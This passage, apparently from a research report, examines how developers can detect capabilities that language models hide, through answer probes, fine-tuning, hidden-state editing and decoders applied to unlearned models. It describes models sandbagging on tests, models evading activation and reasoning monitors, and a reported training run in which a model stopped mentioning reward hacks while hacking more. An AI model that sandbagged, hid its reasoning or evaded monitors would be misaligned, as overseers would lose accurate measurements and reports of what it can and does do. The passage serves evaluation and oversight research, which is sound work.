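An overshoot matters less to a developer with a threshold than it did to the blue team, because the developer mainly needs to know how high a score can go, while the blue team needed to know why it had risen. If users can fine-tune the model, they can get Oak's additional 20 points too, unless the training taught a trick that works only on the test. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models to remove possible sandbagging before measuring capability, even though fine-tuning cannot reliably identify which models were sandbagging.

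### Altering a model to get a conservative estimate

A developer that releases a model only through a website wants to know whether *F* exceeds what users could achieve with prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that it usually does. Since nobody can try every prompt, they test the model under a stronger attack, called model tampering, that alters its weights or hidden states. They compare this to designing a building for loads several times greater than it should ever bear.

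Researchers used eight unlearning methods to make 64 versions of Llama 3 8B that had supposedly lost their knowledge of hazardous biology, and added one version from another group. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, including two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. In one version, unlearning had reduced the score on WMDP's biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to only 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

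The better of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack whose details most of the researchers didn't know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise found at least one highly effective tampering attack for each of 21 open-weight models, though it measured compliance with harmful requests, not hidden knowledge.

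The fine-tuning probably recovered knowledge the models already had more than it taught them new facts. None of the attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single update based on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. One update is very unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

Che and colleagues describe the fine-tuned score as a conservative estimate, not a guaranteed bound, and their results include exceptions. Fine-tuning fell short of the institute's attack on five of the 65 versions. The error rate for a new model could differ from that 8%, because all 65 versions came from the same original model and many were stages of the same training run. On the original Llama 3 8B, which had not undergone unlearning, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack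 71%, so a developer who treated 71% as the upper bound would have been four points too low.

The attacks did not include an answer probe. A developer could test probes the same way, by checking how often the probe reading exceeds the best score from prompts that were not used to choose or train the probe. Until somebody does this on many models, fine-tuning has the better record as a conservative estimate.

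### Editing hidden states instead of weights

Reference grafting, which Tan and colleagues used on their sandbagging models, falls between probing and fine-tuning. It resets the hidden state to its honest value along one direction while the model runs, without changing the weights.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* tested this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The measure was

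share recovered = (edited score − locked score) / (honest score − locked score).

Grafting recovered an average of 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Editing a random direction recovered about 0%, and adding random noise to the weights recovered little more.

The researchers edited up to five layers in each model. They chose the layers where editing brought the sandbagging model's probabilities for the answer letters closest to those in the honest runs, so they didn't need an answer key. They usually compared about 40 honest runs with 40 sandbagging runs. In one model, once the layers were known, two pairs of runs were enough to find a direction that recovered 97% of the lost accuracy.

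These results are stronger evidence of usable knowledge than a probe reading. Grafting sets the same value on every question, so the edit contains no information about which option is correct on a particular question, and the model has to supply the answers itself. With KAPPA, the answers could instead come from the probe.

In an earlier benchmark of elicitation methods, prompting and fine-tuning could unlock such models, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, could not. In the grafting experiments, one model's accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked level to its honest level, then rose sharply. Steering may fail because it moves the value in the right direction but not that far.

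The main difficulty is obtaining honest runs. The researchers could get them by supplying the password, but a developer facing a real sandbagging model could not. Honest runs can come from a different test, since a direction learned from school science questions recovered about 90% of the hidden accuracy on WMDP. But they must involve the same kind of sandbagging, since directions from models told to answer wrongly recovered about 0% in models trained to do so. A direction found without the password recovered only about 28%.

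Niyigaba and colleagues suggest one way around this. They partly unlocked the model by beginning its answer with a phrase that committed it to stating the correct option. They then used the resulting runs as honest examples to help choose which attention heads to edit. Training those edits on a few correct answers raised both password-locked Mistral models to about 52%, well above the scores from full fine-tuning on the same number of examples.

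Grafting failed on circuit-broken models. In one set, it slightly lowered accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the loss. In another circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the answer letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent. When they counted only coherent answers, the recovery was 35%. A low score after fine-tuning or grafting is generally weak evidence about a model built to resist elicitation. An answer probe may still find knowledge in such a model, as Dingeto's did.

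### Reading the results together

The three methods need different data and fail in different ways.

| | Answer probe | Fine-tuning | Reference grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Answer key for ten to several hundred questions | One worked solution for long answers; a few hundred labelled questions for multiple choice | No answer key, but a few pairs of honest and sandbagging runs |
| Cost | One run of the model per question, plus a small classifier | Training the model for each test | Repeated runs of the model to find the direction and layers |
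| What success proves | A classifier can find the answers in the hidden states | The model can give the answers after training | The model can give the answers with its original weights |
| Ways to overshoot | Learning a shortcut; combining facts that the model can't combine | Learning a shortcut; teaching the task | Restoring the answer letter but not coherent text |
| Ways to undershoot | Probing the wrong layer; probing before the model has worked out the answer | Too few or weak examples; selective sandbagging; never trying the good strategy | No suitable honest runs; a lock that one fixed edit can't undo |

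Probes and fine-tuning are the easier pair to combine because both can use the same labelled questions. Suppose again that the model answers 45% of the test questions correctly.

If the probe reads 70% and the fine-tuned model also scores 70%, the model very probably has ability that its original answers didn't show. The probe found the answers before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model can produce them. The two results aren't fully independent, because both methods learned from the same answer key and may rely on the same shortcut. The agreement is more convincing if such shortcuts have been removed from the test.

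If the probe reads 70% but the fine-tuned model still scores 45%, the developer should first suspect inadequate training. Four examples were too few for the Mistral models, and MMLU needed hundreds. If the probe used the final hidden state, full fine-tuning should be able to match it with enough questions. A gap that persists might mean that the model resists training, or that the probe found a pattern that fine-tuning did not. Grafting can help decide between these explanations if the developer has suitable honest runs. The model had the knowledge if the graft also raises the score to about 70%, but a failed graft leaves the question open.

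The probe may read 45% while the fine-tuned model scores 70%. This can happen when the answer appears only after written reasoning, when a sandbagging model chooses a letter without working out the answer, or when the training taught the model something new. The developer can check for new learning by fine-tuning an honest model of similar ability on the same examples. If that model also gains 25 points, the training probably taught both models something new. If it gains only two or three, the tested model was probably hiding ability. Either way, the low probe reading doesn't invalidate the 70%, because the fine-tuned model achieved that score.

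When the probe and fine-tuning results both stay near 45%, the developer has better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than either method provides alone. But both methods can fail on a model that avoids working out the answers, because a few training examples may not be enough to change that behaviour. A low result after training on four examples is therefore weak evidence, but one after several hundred examples from the same test makes simple sandbagging much less likely.

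## When does a high probe reading raise a false alarm?

In the running example, the 70% probe reading is a false alarm if no allowed method could raise the model's own score to the 60% threshold. The extra points may come from the wording of the questions or from how the developer chose the probe, and there are tests for both. A reading can also be right about what a model knows and still overstate the danger, because a model that knows the answers to a test may not be able to help someone do harm.

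### Control tasks

A probe learns from an answer key, so part of its accuracy may come from its own ability to learn patterns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave the probes a control task. Each word in the vocabulary received a random tag from the same set of 45, and kept that tag wherever it appeared. Nothing about language explains these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorizing its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

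selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the network was much better at memorizing but hardly any better at grammar, its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking the network's hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 points while barely reducing its accuracy, but linear probes were still the most selective. This supports using linear classifiers as answer probes.

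A multiple-choice test needs a different control. If the developer gave every question a random letter, the control probe would learn nothing that helps with new questions and would always score about 25%. The control labels have to depend on something that recurs in both the training and the test questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position, which kept position as useful as before but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls,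 by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A developer could adapt this control to the trick of picking the longest option, which scores 46% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The developer would sort the questions into four groups by which letter has the longest option, then shuffle the correct letters within each group, separately for the training and test questions. Where A is the longest option, A would still count as correct about 46% of the time, but knowing biology would no longer help. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scored 46%, the developer would know that the hidden states reveal the longest option and how much accuracy that adds.

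*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises random ones. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, "love" always has the same tag, but in English it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorization is the best strategy for the control, so it is very different from the real task. A low control score therefore shows that a probe memorizes poorly, but the probe may still have learned a real pattern in the questions that is unrelated to the model's knowledge.

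### The same classifier without the model's knowledge

A more direct test is to train the same classifier on the same answer key, but with inputs that don't contain the knowledge in question. Three inputs are useful:

- **The text alone**, for example as counts of the words in each option. Any accuracy above chance comes from the wording.
- **An untrained network** with the same architecture and random weights. Its hidden states mix the words together but contain no learned facts.
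- **A weaker model** that the developer already knows to be safe. It understands ordinary language and common facts but lacks the dangerous ability.

A probe can be highly accurate even on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's training seems to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, so the probe on ELMo relied less on memorizing words.

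The developer should credit the model only with what exceeds the baseline. The earlier correction for guessing can be adapted for this. If *b* is the accuracy of the text-only classifier, the share of questions on which the model's hidden states supply the answer is

*k* = (*P* − *b*) / (1 − *b*),

and the corrected reading, with ordinary guessing on the rest, is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). With *P* at 70% and *b* at 35%, *k* is 54% and the corrected reading is 65%, still above the threshold. With *b* at 46%, the corrected reading is 58% and the alarm disappears. The decision changes when *b* reaches about 44%. This assumes that the wording helps equally on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't.

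With the weaker model, the developer should subtract only the gap between its probe reading and its score, because the model may know many of the answers and subtracting the full reading would remove real knowledge. If the weaker model scores 35% and its probe reads 50%, probing adds 15 points even in a model known to be safe, so only 10 points of the tested model's 25-point gap need another explanation. This may correct too much, because Ye and colleagues found that the gap on rare facts is larger in smaller models.

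Subtracting one accuracy from another can also hide knowledge, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out. Imagine that the wording reveals the answer to 40 questions out of 100, and the hidden states reveal the answer to a different 40 but contain nothing about the wording. Both classifiers score the same, apart from guesses, so the difference is zero. Conditional probing avoids this by giving one classifier both inputs:

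contribution = accuracy(text and hidden state) − accuracy(text).

In the example, the contribution could be up to 40 points. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa, another early language model, they found that some information about parts of speech lasted into much deeper layers than plain subtraction had suggested. With enough training data, the contribution can't be smaller than the plain difference, because the classifier can ignore the text. A cautious developer should therefore use the combined accuracy in place of *P* in the formula for *k*.

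### How good should the text-only classifier be?

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with several text-only classifiers on logic puzzles. The probe used a 2.6-billion-parameter model's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641, so simple word statistics alone gave about 55% of the probe's advantage over chance.

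A stronger text-only classifier, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa, removed the difference. It reached 0.770 from the same text, although it fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled the answers slightly differently. Puzzle difficulty also explained a lot, since prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave 0.686. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question in a second set of puzzles. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, and the word-based classifier in 75%.

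These probes predicted whether the model would succeed and did not choose among answer options, so the figures can't be used to correct an answer probe's reading, but they show how much the excess depends on the baseline. A simple word counter may miss subtle patterns in the wording. A pretrained model like DeBERTa can find more of them, but on a biology test it may also answer from its own knowledge of biology, and subtracting its score would then hide real knowledge in the tested model. A sensible compromise is to use the word counter for the correction and the pretrained model as a warning. If the pretrained model does as well as the probe, the developer should look for patterns in the questions before trusting the reading.

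Other studies of the same kind of prediction have found both small and large contributions from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added hidden states to a baseline that combined the question, the response and the model's answer probabilities. This raised AUROC by about 0.039 on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions and 0.004 on an open-ended task, where the baseline was already close to perfect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether a model would write working code. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe gave 0.881. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that prompt length could predict, so length explained little of its success.

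### Choosing the luckiest probe

A developer can also inflate the reading by trying many probes on the test questions and reporting the best. Suppose it trains one probe at each of 32 layers, each with a true accuracy of 55%, and tests them all on 200 questions. The standard error of each result is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

If luck affected each probe independently, the best of the 32 results would on average be about 2.07 standard errors too high:

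0.55 + 2.07 × 0.035 ≈ 0.62.

The developer would report 62% and apply the stricter safeguards, although no probe was truly better than 55%. A single probe would reach the 60% threshold by luck about 9% of the time, so at least one of the 32 would reach it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.91³² ≈ 0.95).

In a real model, much of the chance variation in probe results is shared across layers, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and the questions are the same. If the 32 probes behaved like five independent ones, the best result would average 59%, and the chance of a false alarm would still be more than a third. Trying several training settings at each layer makes a false alarm more likely.

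To avoid this problem, Di Cicco used 80% of the tasks to choose among eight layers and five settings, then tested the chosen probe once on the other 20%. Over 50 repetitions with different random splits, no layer was chosen more than 16 times, which suggests that chance largely determined which layer came out best. The 0.881 is the average over these 50 tests.

The test questions must also be new to the probe. In earlier work, Kirin split the data by row, although several rows came from the same item, so the test data closely resembled the training data. A developer that shows each question with its options in several orders could have the same problem. All versions of a question, and any near-duplicates, belong on the same side of the split.

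A useful last check is to train a probe on shuffled labels, since it should then score at chance. In one of Kirin's experiments, chance was 28%, but these probes scored 33% to 42%, and Kirin could not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels scored 40%, which is 12 points above chance but only 6 above its own shuffled control.

### Probes that react to fine-tuning

A sandbagging probe may react to fine-tuning itself, whatever its purpose. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that sandbagging probes, as opposed to answer probes, flagged about 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models.

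An answer probe is less exposed to this error. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector *d* to the hidden state for every question. The probe's totals become

*W*(*h* + *d*) + *b* = (*Wh* + *b*) + *Wd*.

The extra term *Wd* is the same for every question, so it may make the answer probe favour one letter, but it can't show which letter is correct on a particular question. The risk of a false alarm comes from using a sandbagging probe to explain a gap that an answer probe has found. The developer should first fine-tune a copy of an honest model on harmless data by the same method. If the sandbagging probe flags that copy too, its alarm is not evidence that the tested model is sandbagging.

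### From knowing an answer to helping someone

A reading that passes all of these tests still measures only recognition, because the classifier picks one of four options. To do harm, a model would have to state the knowledge without seeing the options, use it in a plan, and guide a person who can carry the plan out, and it could fail at any of these steps. For example, the probes that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues trained sometimes recognised answers that the models never produced.

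How well models handle the planning step depends heavily on the task. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for the right choice. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. By contrast, leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), whose tasks combine biology with software. An OpenAI model also wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot.

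*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the last step, a randomized trial. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. One of these models, o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

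Despite this test performance, novices with AI models did not succeed more often. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped with parts of the work. People with them completed the cell-growing task more often (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

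The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The models often gave the novices wrong advice, which was an obstacle in addition to their inexperience. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the DNA-assembly task, which 12 people with AI models completed. The original coding suggested that 56 people had requested the right materials, so most failures seemed to come from poor laboratory skills. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right DNA pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.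 Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

On computer-based tasks, AI models already help novices much more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that developers and governments shouldn't rely on novices' inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

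Evidence from newer models is more limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection, Beam's developer, concluded that neither model helped materially. But the sample was small and included a large outlier, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are still at an early stage.

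RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that, besides succeeding in the laboratory, an attacker would have to obtain materials, turn the agent into a weapon and release it. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement among novices.

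Suppose the developer chose the 60% threshold because earlier models that answered 60% of the questions correctly had given novices noticeable help. Those models could state what they knew. A model that scores 45% with a probe reading of 70% may not be able to state everything it knows, so it may be less dangerous than a model with a behavioural score of 60%. The developer can test this by fine-tuning the model to bring out the knowledge and then giving it planning tasks. If it plans no better than before, the extra knowledge is not yet much use.

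### When overshooting is intended

Defenders of the proposal can reply that a conservative assessment is supposed to overestimate capabilities. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) argues that in biological risk, missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for certainty can also do harm.

This reply justifies a high reading when the excess comes from something in the model that better elicitation might bring out. If the probe beats the text-only classifier by 30 points, for example, the hidden states contain information about the answers, even if nobody has yet found a prompt that makes the model use it. The same reply applies to much of the gap between what a model knows and the harm it can cause. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial gave wrong advice that newer models avoid, so a developer would be unwise to assume that today's obstacles will last. But this second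 argument applies equally to a high behavioural score, so it supports setting a low threshold rather than using a probe.

A high probe reading is a false alarm when it would have been just as high for a model without the knowledge. If a text-only classifier scores 62% on the test, a similar probe could put even an untrained network over a 60% threshold for stricter safeguards. The developer would then apply those safeguards to every model, which it could do without a probe.

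Luck in choosing the probe is also a poor safety margin. In the example with 32 layers, it added about 7 points on a test of 200 questions, but it would have added only about 2 on a test of 2,000. The margin would depend on how many probes the developer tried and how many questions the test had, neither of which affects how dangerous the model is. A developer that wants a margin of 7 points can choose its probe properly and lower the threshold to 53%.

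## Can a low probe reading be produced while the capability remains?

Suppose the developer in the running example gets a probe reading of 40% instead of 70%. Under the proposed rule, the decision depends on the behavioural score of 45%, just as it would without a probe. But the developer may also cite the 40% as evidence that the model has no capability beyond what the behavioural test found, and relax its other checks. That would be a mistake if training had made the knowledge harder to read without removing it, if the developer had chosen a probe that was likely to fail, or if the model had kept the probe from detecting the answer.

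### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning can accidentally produce a misleadingly low probe reading. A developer may try to remove the knowledge and see both the score and the probe reading fall, even though the knowledge survives in another form.

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the WMDP questions. The method pushes a model's hidden states away from their usual values on hazardous text and keeps them close to those values on ordinary text. On the biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%, it lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the larger Yi-34B's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU fell by only 1.5 points.

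Li and colleagues recognised that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge without showing it, so they trained four-way linear probes at every layer. On held-out biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, the probes did only slightly better than chance for both models. Li and colleagues concluded that their method does more than superficially hide the information. A developer who used a linear answer probe as an upper bound would have reached the same conclusion. But Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a little further training can restore "unlearned" knowledge, even in a model whose internal readings were close to chance.

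Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, using decoders that generate text. They trained a separate decoder at each layer of each unlearned model, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each decoder starts from the model's own output weights and, like the model's output stage, turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They trained the decoders on 80% of the questions and answers and tested them on the other 20%. A decoder generates its answer one token at a time, and after each token the model computes a new hidden state for the decoder to use.

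One test question, taken from a news article, asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. After three different unlearning methods, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Each time, the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, output 2005.

For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the answer options from the biosecurity questions and had another language model grade how much hazardous knowledge each written answer contained. They tested four unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. With three of them, the model's own answers revealed almost nothing, but the decoders recovered substantial hazardous content from its hidden states. The fourth was RMU, as later papers call Li and colleagues' method. RMU looked the most successful on the original multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two of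 the others, but the text-writing decoder recovered considerably more hazardous content with RMU than with those two.

### Why the stronger decoder changes the verdict

A four-way probe predicts the correct letter from one hidden state, so unlearning can defeat it just by disturbing the ranking of the four letters at that position. The text-writing decoder reads a new state for every token of the answer, so it can draw the relevant facts from several states, and it never has to connect them with a letter. It is also far larger, with about 131 million weights for Zephyr (4,096 numbers per hidden state times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), compared with 16,384 for the four-way probe. A few hundred questions may be enough to adapt the decoder because its starting weights already connect hidden states with words.

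A decoder this large, trained on 80% of the questions, may also produce plausible answers to the rest because they cover similar topics in similar wording. A developer could check this by training the same decoder on a model that never saw the hazardous material. The grades also measure how much an answer reveals, not how often it is correct, so they are not directly comparable with a 60% accuracy threshold. The study is therefore better evidence that a linear reading can miss retained knowledge than of how much it misses.

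Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its final hidden state still contains. In the notation used earlier, the model multiplies its final state *u* by a matrix *U* to get its scores. Suppose the fact determines how far *u* lies along some direction *v*, and *Uv* has the same value for every token. Moving *u* along *v* then changes every token's score by the same amount. The output probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same.

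Let *S* be the fact, *Z* the token the model outputs and *C* the text so far. Let *μ* be the average position along *v* for a given fact, *τ*² the variance of random noise around it, and *ε* the amount by which *Uv* departs from a constant. If *μ* and the noise are both normally distributed, the theorem gives

information about *S* in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + Var(*μ*)/*τ*²),

information about *S* in *Z*, given *C* ≤ *ε*² Var(*μ*).

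The two limits depend on different parts of the model. If Var(*μ*) is 15 times *τ*² and *ε* is zero, the output contains no information about the fact, but the hidden state contains at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, enough to specify one of four equally likely letters.

This explains how a fact can disappear from a model's answers but remain in its hidden states, though it does not prove that any particular unlearning method works this way. It also does not explain why the linear probes of 2024 failed. A newly fitted linear probe could read information that lies along a single direction, so the knowledge those probes missed must have been in another form or at another position, or the probes were trained on too few questions to find it.

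### Why a developer might prefer a weak probe

If a high reading triggers stricter safeguards, a low one saves the developer time and money. The developer can get a low reading without falsifying anything. It can probe the final layer on the grounds that there is a proof for that layer, although Dingeto's probe worked best near the middle of the network. It can train the probe on 50 questions because dangerous questions are scarce, and insist on a linear classifier because larger ones memorize more. Each choice is defensible, and some also help to prevent false alarms, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer was being cautious or self-interested.

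A developer can also bias the result through the way it checks for mistakes. Suppose the probe's true accuracy is 62%, the threshold is 60%, and each test uses 200 new questions. A single reading falls below 60% about a quarter of the time. If the developer accepts a low reading at once but looks for a fault and repeats the test after every high one, its chance of a reading below the threshold within three attempts is

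1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58.

Picking the lowest reading from many layers biases the result downward through chance, just as picking the highest biases it upward. People who do this may believe they are only being thorough.

The developer can also change the model, for example by training 20 versions with different unlearning settings and releasing the one with the lowest probe reading. Even if no version was trained on the reading, choosing this way favours versions whose remaining knowledge the probe can't detect.

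Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning rather than on a probe. The estimate comes from an existing small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before.

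If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Disclosed hacks fell from about 89 to 80, and undisclosed hacks rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The comparison with probes holds in one important respect, because training that rewards a better measurement can improve the measurement without improving what it is supposed to measure. But a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, whereas an answer in its hidden states may be part of the computation that produces its output. Removing every readable trace of that answer could therefore reduce the model's ability. Google also looked for signs of bad behaviour in text, while a developer with an answer probe refits a classifier to measure knowledge. The episode is a good reason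 not to train against a probe, but a developer can't use it to predict how far the reading would fall.

Reisizadeh and colleagues provide a closer parallel, because they trained models against decoders to remove knowledge more thoroughly. Their method, PARS, repeatedly refits decoders at several layers and penalizes the model when the decoders recover the unwanted material. They tested it only on harmless material, namely news articles and facts about invented authors.

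For the news articles, the score was how closely the model's continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. PARS lowered it from 56.3 to 0.9. After brief further training on a small part of the material, the score rose to 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a rival method designed to resist such recovery. Some of the increase may be new memorization of the articles used in that training. PARS apparently removed more of what the model had memorized than its rival did, but much less than one would infer from the score of 0.9.

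After PARS, the decoder at layer 28 also failed to find the year of the stag party. But layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS had trained against, so this result is weak evidence that the year was gone. A developer that uses probes to improve unlearning needs to check the result with decoders at layers it did not train against.

### When the model evades the probe

Experiments have shown that models can evade monitors that read their activations. Most of these monitors are classifiers whose weights are set before the model is tested. A linear classifier of this kind computes a single number from the hidden state and raises an alarm when the number is too high. A model can evade it just by keeping that number low, and the information may remain in the hidden state in a form that the monitor does not detect.

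A developer records the model's hidden states, then uses the answer key to fit an answer probe to them. If the model represents the correct answer in an unusual way, the training questions contain examples of it, and the new probe can learn it. To evade the probe, the model would have to avoid any pattern linking its hidden states to the correct letters that a classifier could learn from a few hundred questions. This is much harder than evading a fixed monitor, so success against fixed monitors doesn't show that a model could also evade a newly fitted answer probe.

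A refitted probe can also read low while the capability remains. A sandbagging model may never work out the answer, or may represent it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The PARS experiments show that training can work against refitted decoders too, though researchers designed the training to do this and the model did not do it on its own.

Nobody knows whether a frontier model could hide answers from refitted probes without such training, or whether learning to evade one kind of monitor would make a model better at evading others. Written reasoning is a partial comparison. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. Hiding an answer in the hidden states might also reduce performance. That would limit a model that wanted to hide something and still do well, but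 not a sandbagging model, which is trying to get a low score anyway.

A developer may also not know that its model has this kind of control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its written reasoning than any model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. A test of how well models can control their hidden states, with refitted answer probes as the target, would address the same problem for probe readings.

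### Safeguards for the measurement

The simplest protection against convenient choices is for the developer to commit to its method before anyone sees a reading. It would write down which layers and token positions it will probe, which decoders it will use, how it will divide the questions, and when it may repeat a test. The plan should also require enough training data. If the reading is 42% with 125 training questions, 49% with 250 and 55% with 500, it is still rising, and the developer can't treat 55% as the most that a probe would find.

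An outside tester can check that the developer followed the plan, and can test layers and decoders that the developer did not choose. The tester should keep some questions secret so that the developer can't tune the model or the probe to them. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon already has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and manipulation. A tester who uses probes needs more access than one who only sends prompts, because the model's hidden states are not in its normal output.

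Before anyone relies on a low reading, the protocol should detect knowledge in models that are known to hide it. These positive controls could include password-locked models, but copies of the model under test would be most relevant, because a layer that works well for probing in one network may work badly in another. The developer could teach a copy some harmless invented facts, confirm that it can answer questions about them, train it to withhold the answers, and then run the complete protocol on it. The facts could resemble the material in one of the tests that Reisizadeh and colleagues used, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors.

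The controls should also include unlearned models, because a linear probe can do well on every password-locked model in the set and still miss what a decoder that generates text finds in an unlearned one.

A few successes prove little. If the protocol finds the hidden knowledge in all *n* controls, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With ten controls, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 controls. The calculation treats the controls as independent, so ten slightly different versions of one locked model provide less evidence than it assumes. It also applies only to the kinds of hiding that the controls represent.

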